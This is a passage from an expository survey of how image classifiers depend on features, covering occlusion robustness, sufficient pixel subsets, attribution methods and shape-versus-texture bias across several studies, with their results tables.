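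Adding noise to an input is milder than removing it. Moayeri and colleagues chose noise because it preserves the image's content. A network that does well under light noise on the object may therefore still be using the object. The results also vary by class. For images of ships and birds, many networks were more sensitive to noise in the background than on the object, which suggests that they used the water or the sky.

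### When training on covered images raises accuracy

Accuracy and robustness may sometimes go together. If some training pictures hide a cat's ears, the network can reduce its error on those pictures only by using other features. That should help with covered test images, and also with ordinary ones where the cat faces away from the camera.

Covering parts of training images can raise ordinary accuracy, as Fong and Vedaldi found on ImageNet in 2019. On CIFAR-10, Harris and colleagues tested CutOut and random erasing, which hide part of an image without adding an object from another. CutOut raised the accuracy of their smaller network from 94.63% to 95.80%, and random erasing raised it to 95.76%. Both did slightly better than MixUp, which hides nothing. On CIFAR-100, where there is more room for improvement, CutOut raised accuracy from 75.22% to 76.65%, and FMix raised it to 79.85%.

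The covered images don't need to look natural to the network for this to work. Marcu found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by 12.6 points when the test images were mixed with MixUp and by 25.6 points with FMix, yet FMix is the better way to train this network.

This is evidence against the idea that accuracy and robustness are unrelated. It shows that one change in training can improve both, but not that a more accurate network will be more robust, since other ways of raising accuracy might not improve robustness. Patch Mixing improved ConvNeXt-T's results on all three tests with hidden objects without changing its accuracy on intact images.

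The gain in accuracy from CutMix also does not prove that the networks use more features. Harris and colleagues give another explanation, that CutMix greatly increases the number of different images the network sees and so limits overfitting. A network could benefit from this by learning the same few features more reliably.

### Can robustness predict test accuracy?

If we could predict from a network's robustness how well it will do on new images, we could rank networks without a test set. Marcu describes a 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, in which entrants had to predict how well trained networks would do on new data using only the networks and their training images. The networks were fairly simple, varied in size, and were trained on six image collections. All had almost no error on their training images.

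Accuracy on the training images was close to perfect for all the networks, so it was useless for ranking them. Several entrants instead distorted the training images, usually with a method like MixUp, and measured how well each network still classified them. The winners, Natekar and Sharma, combined this with the DB index, which is lower when a layer of the network separates the classes better.

It makes sense that this worked in the competition. Two networks may both fit their training images perfectly, even if one has learned patterns that hold for similar images and the other has fitted the details of each training image. Blending in another image disturbs those details, so the second network should lose more accuracy. Marcu suggests that a lack of robustness could indicate stronger overfitting in these circumstances, but points out that none of the networks in the competition had trained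 on distorted images. A network that has trained on a distortion can become robust to it through that training alone.

Marcu's own MixUp network was more accurate than the FMix network on blended training images (90.2% against 87.2%) but slightly less accurate on intact test images (95.2% against 95.5%). Marcu also tried a variant of MixUp that blends the images as usual but keeps only one image's label.

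| | Ordinary | FMix | MixUp with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact test images | 94.52% | 95.51% | 93.39% |
| Accuracy on blended training images | 86.83% | 87.18% | 87.53% |
| DB index, first layer | 4.26 | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| DB index, last layer | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.05 |

The one-label MixUp network has the lowest test accuracy and the highest average accuracy on blended images. The differences in the second row are small, and the five runs varied enough that we shouldn't put much weight on their order. This is also a problem for the method, which has to distinguish networks that differ by two points on the test set. The DB index of the first layer, which the winners used, is nearly the same for all three. The index of the last layer distinguishes them, but it wrongly puts the one-label network well ahead of the ordinary one, which has higher test accuracy.

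The example covers only three networks, and Marcu calls it limited. A measure can misrank a few networks and still be right on average. But the example suggests that the measure succeeded in the competition partly because the range of networks there was narrow. Martin and Mahoney, whom Marcu cites, similarly worried that such competitions reward methods tailored to a fixed setting.

### Robust networks that have learned nothing general

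The most extreme counterexamples are networks that memorise random labels and can only guess on test images. Marcu trained one of them with MixUp. It was right on only 10% of new images, but it scored 90.6% on blended versions of its training images, compared with 86.8% for an ordinary network trained on the correct labels.

MixUp training had prepared that network for blended images, which may explain its robustness. A second result is harder to explain this way. Marcu trained one network on correct labels and another on random labels, both without mixing images, and then hid 30% of each training image. Both networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly. The thesis gives their accuracies after the removal as 0.37 and 44.61.

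These figures must be in different units. Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so 0.37 is almost certainly a fraction rather than a percentage. The network trained on correct labels therefore kept an accuracy of about 37%, and the one trained on random labels kept 44.6%. The difference is between seven and eight points, much smaller than it looks in print, but it still favours the network trained on random labels, which is useless on new images.

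Marcu concludes that a network can memorise an image without depending on every pixel, and that the network trained on random labels makes more use of the context around the object. This is plausible, because a network with random labels has to recognise the individual photograph rather than the kind of animal in it. A cat's ears are then no more useful than the pattern of the carpet, and any distinctive detail can help, wherever it is in the image. If so, the less accurate network may well use more of the picture.

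Another possible explanation is that the cover misleads the second network less because random labels remove any link between how the cover looks and a class such as "truck". This could happen even if the second network uses no more of the image than the first. Repeating the test with covers that don't push the ordinary network towards any one class would help distinguish between the two explanations.

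## How many pixels does a prediction depend on?

The tests so far remove features from many images and measure how accuracy changes. Researchers can also examine which pixels a single prediction depends on. One way is to look for a sufficient subset, a part of the image that is enough by itself for the model to keep its prediction. Another is attribution, which scores every pixel by importance.

Accurate networks often need very few pixels to keep a prediction, but they may use others too. The size of a sufficient subset may therefore be smaller than the number of pixels the model uses.

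### Finding a sufficient subset

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, find sufficient subsets by removing pixels one at a time. Write $f(x_S)$ for the model's confidence in its original answer when only the pixels in $S$ are visible and all others have their average value in the data. The goal is the smallest $S$ for which $f(x_S)\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99. There are far too many possible sets to check, so the method takes a shortcut called backward selection:

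1. Start with the whole image.
2. For each visible pixel, calculate what the confidence would be if that pixel were masked too.
3. Mask the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest, and record it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels are visible.
5. Put the pixels back in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, and stop when the confidence reaches $\tau$.

The search continues to the last pixel because confidence can fall below $\tau$ and then recover as more pixels are removed. Removing any single pixel from the final subset would lower the confidence below $\tau$, but the search may miss a smaller subset elsewhere in the image.

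A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the search runs the network about 525,000 times. An ImageNet photograph of 299×299 pixels would take about 4 billion runs. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster version for large images. It uses gradients, which measure how quickly the confidence changes as each pixel fades, and masks 100 pixels at a time.

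### Confident answers from 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues applied the original search to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used the test images that each network classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, between 2.2% and 2.5% of the pixels (about 22 to 26) were enough to keep the confidence at 99%.

They then kept the last 5% of pixels remaining in the search for each image and replaced the rest with zeros. They tested the original networks on these images and trained new networks on them. For comparison, they did the same with a random 5% of the pixels.

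| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Original network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Original network, random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network trained on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network trained on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people who tried to classify images with 5% of the pixels were right only 19% of the time. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained on them can classify test images.

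The new networks' accuracy may overstate how much information those pixels contain. The search looks for pixels that support the original network's answer, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal that answer. Results in the paper's supplement fit this explanation. ResNet20s trained on pixels selected with a ResNet18 scored 94.9%, better than the 92.5% they reach on whole images. ResNet18s trained on pixels selected with a ResNet20 scored only 92.5%. In both cases, the new networks did about as well as the network used for the selection. It would be strange for a ResNet20 to do better with a twentieth of each image unless the selection added information. The random pixels don't have this problem, and they still allow about 50% accuracy.

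The selected pixels are also specific to one network. A ResNet18 scored 94.8% on its own pixel subsets, but a second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, scored 25.8% on them without retraining.

Carter and colleagues used the faster search on ImageNet with a network called Inception v3. On average, 9.1% of an image was enough for 90% confidence. These subsets of pixels often lay near the image's borders and outside the object. The subset for a pizza included the edge of the plate and the table, and the subset for a traffic light included the sky.

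The position of these pixels depends partly on the search. On CIFAR-10, the original search selected many pixels along the bottom border for ResNet20, but most of this pattern disappeared when Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. The faster search also favoured the edges of CIFAR-10 images in a network where the original search did not. So although the border pixels on ImageNet are enough for a confident answer, we can't conclude that the network normally relies on the borders more than on the object.

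The result also varies between networks. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 77.2% on whole ImageNet images to 73.9% on its own selected 10% of pixels, while a ResNet50's fell from 76.1% to 45.1%.

### Subset size and accuracy

If a larger subset meant that a network used more of the image, comparing subset size with accuracy would show whether more accurate networks use more of it. Carter and colleagues made this comparison in three ways.

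Within the same network, correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had larger pixel subsets than misclassified ones at every confidence threshold. This was surprising because the networks were less confident about the images they misclassified, and lower confidence should make it harder to reach the threshold with only a few pixels.

Carter and colleagues also combined networks into ensembles. An ensemble of five ResNet18s scored 96.1%, compared with an average of 95.2% for single networks, and it needed larger subsets of pixels to make confident predictions. They suggest that the networks in the ensemble rely on different patterns, so the ensemble is confident only when several of those patterns are present.

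Finally, they tried input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. This also made the subsets larger, but lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur and other damage. Dropout therefore combined larger subsets with lower ordinary accuracy, whereas the ensembles had higher ordinary accuracy as well as larger subsets.

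A network's subsets can also grow without any change in the features it uses. Calibration adjusts a network's confidence so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Carter and colleagues calibrated each network by dividing all of its logits by the same number, which never changes the top-ranked class. After calibration, ResNet18's average subset grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. VGG16's grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, although only 23 test images still reached 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues therefore warn against comparing subset sizes between uncalibrated networks.

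### Smaller subsets in more accurate networks

In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) count a subset of pixels as sufficient if the model still ranks the original class first, with no minimum confidence. Their tool, ReX, divides an image into four parts and masks every combination of them. It then splits the parts that preserve the answer into smaller ones and repeats the test. After 20 rounds from different random divisions, it ranks the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the answer. It adds them to a blank image in that order until the model ranks the original class first.

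They ran ReX on 15 networks from five families, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the range within each family for the 500 images that had labels.

| Family | Average subset, share of image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

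More accurate networks generally had smaller subsets. Across the 15 networks, the correlation between accuracy and subset size is −0.85, calculated from the paper's figures. It is weaker, at −0.44, among the nine ConvNeXt, EVA and ViT networks, whose accuracies are too close to rank reliably with 500 images. The most accurate network, ViT Large, needed about twice as much of the image as the ConvNeXt that needed the least.

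If subset size measured how much of the image a network uses, the most accurate networks would use the least, contrary to the usual inference. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small subsets may be a sign of overfitting, and call the large networks "myopic". But they also think that subset size may reflect how well a network handles unfamiliar masked images. A network that can recognise a seashell from a fragment will have a small subset even if it uses the whole shell when all of it is visible. If the mask disrupts a network's predictions, the network will need more visible pixels to compensate. The Inception networks might therefore have large subsets because of the mask, not because they use more of the image.

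The subsets also lay in different places. Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap between two subsets with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both subsets. It is 1 for identical subsets and 0 for subsets that share no pixels. For pairs of the best networks from different families, the average coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Some of this disagreement is due to size. Even if EVA Giant's pixels always lay inside Inception V4's much larger subset, the coefficient for subsets of average size would be only about 0.38, compared with the 0.14 measured for this pair.

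Unlike Carter and colleagues, Kelly and colleagues found that incorrect predictions had larger subsets than correct ones, by about 2.6% of the image. The difference in definitions might explain this. Carter and colleagues studied only mistakes the network made with high confidence, while Kelly and colleagues included uncertain ones. In an uncertain prediction, two classes may have similar scores, and it may take more pixels to put the original class ahead. The studies also used different networks, images and searches, so we can't be sure which difference matters.

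### The only evidence, or one copy of it?

A small sufficient subset of pixels may contain all the evidence that a model uses. Or the model may use evidence from all over the image, even though any small piece of it would be enough. Counting the pixels in one sufficient subset doesn't distinguish between these cases, but counting the separate sufficient subsets in an image can help.

The 2018 method of Carter and colleagues includes this count. After finding one subset, the search masks it and looks for another among the remaining pixels, until those pixels can't support the original answer. The search should stop after one subset if the model relies on only one small region, and find several if any of several regions is enough. Carter and colleagues prove this for simple models. When a model takes the highest score from several separate groups of features, each enough for the answer, the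 search returns every group. When the model takes the lowest score, so that all the groups must be present, the search returns one subset that contains them all.

Consider again a label with three identical copies in the input, and models that use one or all of them.

| Model | Features used | Size of first subset | Separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote, masked features don't vote | 3 | 1 | 3 |
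| Majority vote, masked features vote against | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Requires all three copies | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first two models both have a subset of size 1, but they differ in the number of separate subsets. The second and third rows describe the same model with different masks. If masked features count against the answer, the model needs two visible copies to reach it, so the third copy can't form a subset alone. The search then returns one subset of two features and misses the third copy. Allowing subsets to overlap would reveal it, since any two of the three copies are enough.

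The small subsets in the two studies above leave this question open. Carter and colleagues looked for only one subset in each CIFAR-10 image. Kelly and colleagues studied only the subset that ReX ranked highest, and they say it may not be the only information relevant to the model.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) shows that one image can contain several separate subsets of pixels that are each enough to produce the same label. In a photograph that a ResNet50 classified as "tennis racket", two subsets included part of the racket and a third showed part of the player's shorts. The shorts alone gave slightly higher confidence, about 0.25 compared with 0.23. A search that stopped after one subset could make the network look sensible or absurd, depending on which subset it found.

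A sufficient subset can also leave out pixels that strongly affect the output. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small subset that was enough for a ResNet50 to answer "ladybug", as it did for the whole photograph. Adding at most 20 other pixels from the photograph changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. In another photograph, a very small subset was enough to make "washbasin" the top answer, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger subset gave 0.76, higher than the 0.6 for the whole image. To match the original confidence, they needed 82% of the image, including pixels that lowered the confidence.

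### Many parts together, or many alternatives

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into 49 squares. They replaced some squares with a blurred copy and searched for the smallest combinations of unblurred squares that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence on the whole image. They counted several combinations per image, and these could overlap, unlike those from the 2018 method.

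Jiang and colleagues then removed squares from each combination and counted how many of the smaller combinations still gave at least half of the original confidence. A high count means that the network's confidence falls gradually as squares are removed. They call such a network compositional, because it builds its answer from many parts. They call a network disjunctive if it needs only a few squares but can use any of several different combinations.

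| Network | Accuracy | Combinations per image | Squares in each | Smaller combinations with half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | 80.0% | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 81.2% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

ResNet50-C2 is a ResNet50 with more modern training. The distilled DeiT-S is a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. It is as accurate as Swin-T but needs fewer squares and is much less compositional, so two networks with equal accuracy can combine evidence differently.

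Normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, had the largest effect. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation works across channels. Switching a modified ConvNeXt-T from layer to batch normalisation reduced the last count from 3,090 to 673. The average combination stayed at about 6.5 squares, and accuracy changed by only half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that with batch normalisation, a few very active channels can dominate the answer.

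These counts need some caution because a few images could account for much of the average. A combination of 6 squares contains only 62 smaller ones, but a combination of 15 contains 32,766. The counts also depend on how the squares are filled. When Jiang and colleagues used grey squares instead of blurred ones, ConvNeXt-T's count fell from 5,360 to 769.

Chockler and colleagues object that a combination can pass the threshold even if another class comes first. If the network's confidence on the whole image is 0.3, a combination that gives 0.27 passes the 90% test even if another class gets 0.5. This can't happen when the original confidence is above about 0.56, because 90% of it is more than 0.5. But the objection always applies to the last column of the table, where half of the original confidence is enough to pass.

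Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the pixels important to one network were useful to another. They revealed an image gradually, starting with the pixels most important to the first network, and recorded the second network's confidence. They scaled confidence so that 0 was the level on a fully blurred image and 1 the level on the whole image. ConvNeXt-T averaged 0.82 with pixels chosen for VGG19, an older network, while VGG19 averaged 0.65 with pixels chosen for ConvNeXt-T. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those newer networks use. Since the newer networks are more accurate, this is some evidence that higher accuracy indicates the use of more features. But VGG19 may have scored lower only because it handles partly blurred images less well.

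### How attribution divides the credit

Attribution methods score every pixel rather than finding only one subset, but they still need a rule for dividing credit between redundant features.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a prediction, imagine revealing the features one at a time and recording how much each changes the model's score. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

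$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $\pi$ is an order, $P_i^\pi$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are visible.

An input gradient is a simpler method that measures how much the score would change if one pixel's value changed slightly and the others stayed the same. The table compares the two methods on models with two features. Both features equal 1, and masking a feature sets it to 0.

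| Model | Score | Shapley values | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Both features are required | $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Only the first is used | $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Shapley values are the same for a model in which either of two features is enough and a model that requires both. Gradients differ between the two models, but they are zero for both features when either is enough, because slightly changing one has no effect while the other is present. Searching for sufficient subsets would find two subsets of one feature each in the first model and one subset of two features in the second.

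Redundancy also makes it harder to count important pixels. If any one of 100 pixels is enough, each has a Shapley value of 0.01, and the number of high-scoring pixels could be zero. Shapley values also depend on how removed features are replaced. If the two features are always identical, conditional sampling gives them equal Shapley values even for the model in the last row, whose output never depends on $x_2$.

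### Do gradients find the useful pixels?

In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested gradients on trained networks with a measure called DiffROAR, which adapts remove-and-retrain. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. They then trained one new network on images with only the top-ranked pixels and another on images with only the bottom-ranked ones. If $k$ is the share of pixels kept, then

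$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with top }k-\text{accuracy with bottom }k.$$

A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients are more useful for predicting the label. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the value was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Adversarially trained networks had positive values.

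Like remove-and-retrain, DiffROAR doesn't test the original network directly, so Shah and colleagues also built images in which they knew where the information was. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, and the digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers. Yet ordinary networks had large gradients on both halves. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only in the top half.

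Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradients for one image also highlight places where other images have useful features. They prove that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, each image has one informative block, which can appear at any position in the first half. The gradient for an image is equally large at all of these positions, including those without the block, and zero in the second half.

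The gradients may still describe the network accurately, since a digit in the other half would affect the answer. But a count of pixels with large gradients would then include pixels that could contain evidence, as well as those that did.

### Importance scores that follow salience

Attribution can also highlight a feature simply because it stands out. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each and was no help. The third had no watermarks.

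The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar test images and fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including an approximation of Shapley values called Gradient SHAP. In watermarked images, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. Without the watermark, the same area received about average importance. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the importance scores, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3% of the variation.

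A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network, gave similar results. Clark and colleagues also reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that darker pixels had higher values, and trained new networks. The pictures were unchanged, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. This suggests that some of the scores depended on the size of the pixel values.

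High importance for a useless watermark can be correct, because a network may use the watermark to work out what the animal underneath looks like, much as the linear model in the retraining example used uninformative features to cancel noise. Networks trained without watermarks can't have learned to do this, but a watermark might still disturb their predictions. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the version where the watermark was a clue. The near-identical importance scores for the first two groups are harder to defend, because the watermark misled one group and barely affected the other.

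Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with the default settings for each attribution method, so the methods may work better with other networks or settings. Changing how often the watermark appeared on cats and dogs revealed the networks' reliance on it much more clearly than the importance scores did.

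## Do networks rely on shape, texture or colour, and why do the measures disagree?

A classifier can recognise an object by its shape, texture or colour. Researchers disagree about which matters most for networks trained on ImageNet, largely because they measure reliance in different ways. When an image's shape and texture suggest different classes, the networks usually classify it by texture. When researchers remove one attribute at a time, the networks seem to depend more on shape in one study and more on texture in another.

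### What a forced choice measures

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built the test that started the dispute. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, from the same 16 categories. They then combined them with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the resulting 1,280 images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. "Cat" counts as a shape decision, "elephant" counts as a texture decision, and the score ignores all other answers. If $n_s$ is the number of shape decisions and $n_t$ the number of texture decisions, then

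$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. A ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Like Marcu's test with mismatched digits and photographs, this forced choice shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, but not how many cues it can use. Suppose one network gives each class three points for a matching texture and two for a matching shape, while another uses only texture. Both classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant every time, so both have a shape bias of zero. But if the texture is missing, the first network can still recognise the cat, while the second can do no better than chance.

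Geirhos and colleagues replaced any source picture that any of their four networks got wrong, so the networks could recognise each texture when nothing contradicted it. But the object photographs contained texture as well as shape, so this check doesn't show that the networks could recognise the objects by shape alone. The networks were much less accurate than people on black silhouettes, perhaps partly because silhouettes look so unlike the networks' training images.

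The ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They made separate images for the two cues, with white contours on black for shape and rearranged patches from inside the object for texture. They measured a network's sensitivity to each cue from the rank it gave the correct label among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An image scores 1 if the correct label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and 1/100 if it ranks hundredth, and the sensitivity is the average score.

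In their results, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% on the cue-conflict images, while one with strong adversarial training had 74%. But the adversarially trained network had lower shape sensitivity (0.43 compared with 0.56) and lower texture sensitivity (0.50 compared with 0.57). So it chose shape more often when the cues conflicted, even though it was worse at recognising shapes.

The test images may favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class fills more of the picture. Style transfer also carries over colour and fragments of shape. Consistent with this criticism, Geirhos and colleagues found in a control experiment that networks preferred texture less strongly when it filled only the object's outline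 and the background was white.

Burgert and colleagues also suspect that people favoured shape because they answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines. The icons are unlikely to explain all of the human shape bias, since people in another control experiment still showed a substantial bias when told to ignore shape and report the texture.

### Shuffled patches

Another test cuts an image into a grid and shuffles the pieces. Each piece keeps its texture, but the object loses its overall shape. Researchers often take a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the network relies on shape.

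Marcu and Prügel-Bennett ran both tests on networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The middle columns show how often the networks named the shape class or the texture class of a cue-conflict image.

| Training | Shape class | Texture class | Accuracy on shuffled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.6% | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| MixUp | 12.0% | 27.8% | 17.8% |
| FMix | 10.4% | 19.9% | 34.5% |
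| CutMix | 10.5% | 23.7% | 42.3% |

The ordinary and CutMix networks choose the shape class almost equally often, yet the CutMix network is three times as accurate on shuffled images. If the shuffling test measured reliance on shape, this gap would mean that the ordinary network relies on shape far more. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett attribute much of the gap to the edges between the shuffled pieces. A high data interference index showed that these edges pushed ordinary networks towards particular classes. They conclude that patch shuffling is an unfair measure of shape bias.

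Their evidence shows that the two tests disagree, but not that the cue-conflict test is right. The networks may have scored similarly, at 10% to 12%, because none of them could recognise many shapes in the stylised images. Guessing among 16 categories would give about 6%. Two networks can also make the same choices when cues conflict but differ in how well they perform without shape, like the two imaginary networks above.

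Shuffling doesn't remove all shape information either. As Marcu and Prügel-Bennett note, a cat's pointed ear may survive intact inside one piece. A network that recognises the ear would do well on the shuffled image, and the test would wrongly count this as reliance on texture.

### Suppressing one attribute at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how much accuracy a network loses without a cue, rather than which cue wins a conflict. They weakened each attribute in two ways:

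- For shape, they shuffled the pieces of a grid or rotated each piece in place.
- For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves strong edges, or a Gaussian blur, which smooths everything.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale or shuffled its colour channels.

The main results use the first method in each pair. A 3×3 grid breaks up an object's overall shape, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up the shape of its parts, called "local shape" in the paper.

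They compared networks by relative accuracy. If $A_{\text{orig}}$ is accuracy on the original images, $A_{\text{sup}}$ accuracy after suppression and $A_{\text{chance}}$ the accuracy of guessing, then

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{sup}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

A relative accuracy of 1 means that the network lost no accuracy, and 0 means that it performs at chance. For example, if accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75% to 18%, relative accuracy would be about 0.24.

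That was in fact the average over the 1,000 ImageNet classes when they suppressed local shape for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.62 when they suppressed texture. The network lost more from shuffling than from smoothing in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls, where a small piece of the pattern can be enough to identify the class.

The comparison with people used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories. Twenty people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, in only one version, and then picked a category from a list of words rather than icons. Here relative accuracy is accuracy after suppression divided by accuracy on the originals. The last column gives approximate accuracy on the full ImageNet task.

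| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 | – |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 74% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 80% |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 84% |
| Swin | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 83% |
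| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 78% |

People and networks both lost the most accuracy when the parts of objects were broken up, but people lost much less than the basic ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, came closest to people. Modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's relative accuracy without local shape, so this weakness can be reduced without changing the network's design.

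Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks mainly rely on local shape. They also tested ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and then on other photograph collections, using images with two of the three attributes removed. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour.

To test whether the seams between shuffled pieces could explain the results, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8×8 grid over images without moving the pieces. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the seams alone and 0.07 with full shuffling. The modern one scored 0.55 and 0.34. As they say, shuffling does more than add seams, but the seams alone produced about half of the loss in the first network and about two thirds in the second. Some of that loss may come from the lines cutting through contours, so it may not all be an artefact. Still, the criticism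 from Marcu and Prügel-Bennett applies to a large part of the effect on fine grids.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression tests with a ResNet-50 on five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. On photographs, removing local shape again reduced performance the most. On most of the medical collections, removing colour caused a substantial loss, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. On aerial images, smoothing the texture did much more damage than in the other two domains, and removing colour also mattered. Many aerial classes, such as fields and residential areas, look more like repeating patterns than objects with an outline.

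Pretraining accounts for some of these differences. The photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while the medical and aerial ones were trained from scratch. Photograph networks that Burgert and colleagues trained from scratch relied more on texture and colour. Pretraining the aerial networks on ImageNet made them up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour. The broad pattern remained in both cases, so the same network design can rely on different attributes depending on the images it learns from.

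### Calibrating the damage

The fall in accuracy after suppressing an attribute depends on both how much the network relies on that attribute and how much information the suppression destroys. Burgert and colleagues' checks of their own methods suggest that their two treatments destroyed unequal amounts of information. The bilateral filter left 52% of their texture measure, whereas 6×6 shuffling left only 18% of their shape measure. These percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because they describe different properties of an image.

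Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to measure both kinds of damage on one scale. (This is a different group from the Jiang and colleagues who counted combinations of unblurred squares.) To show why low-level measures aren't enough, they point out that moving a photograph five pixels to the side greatly lowers its shape scores, though the object is just as easy to recognise.

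Their scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), measures how much harder it becomes to separate the classes. They calculate it without using the networks under test:

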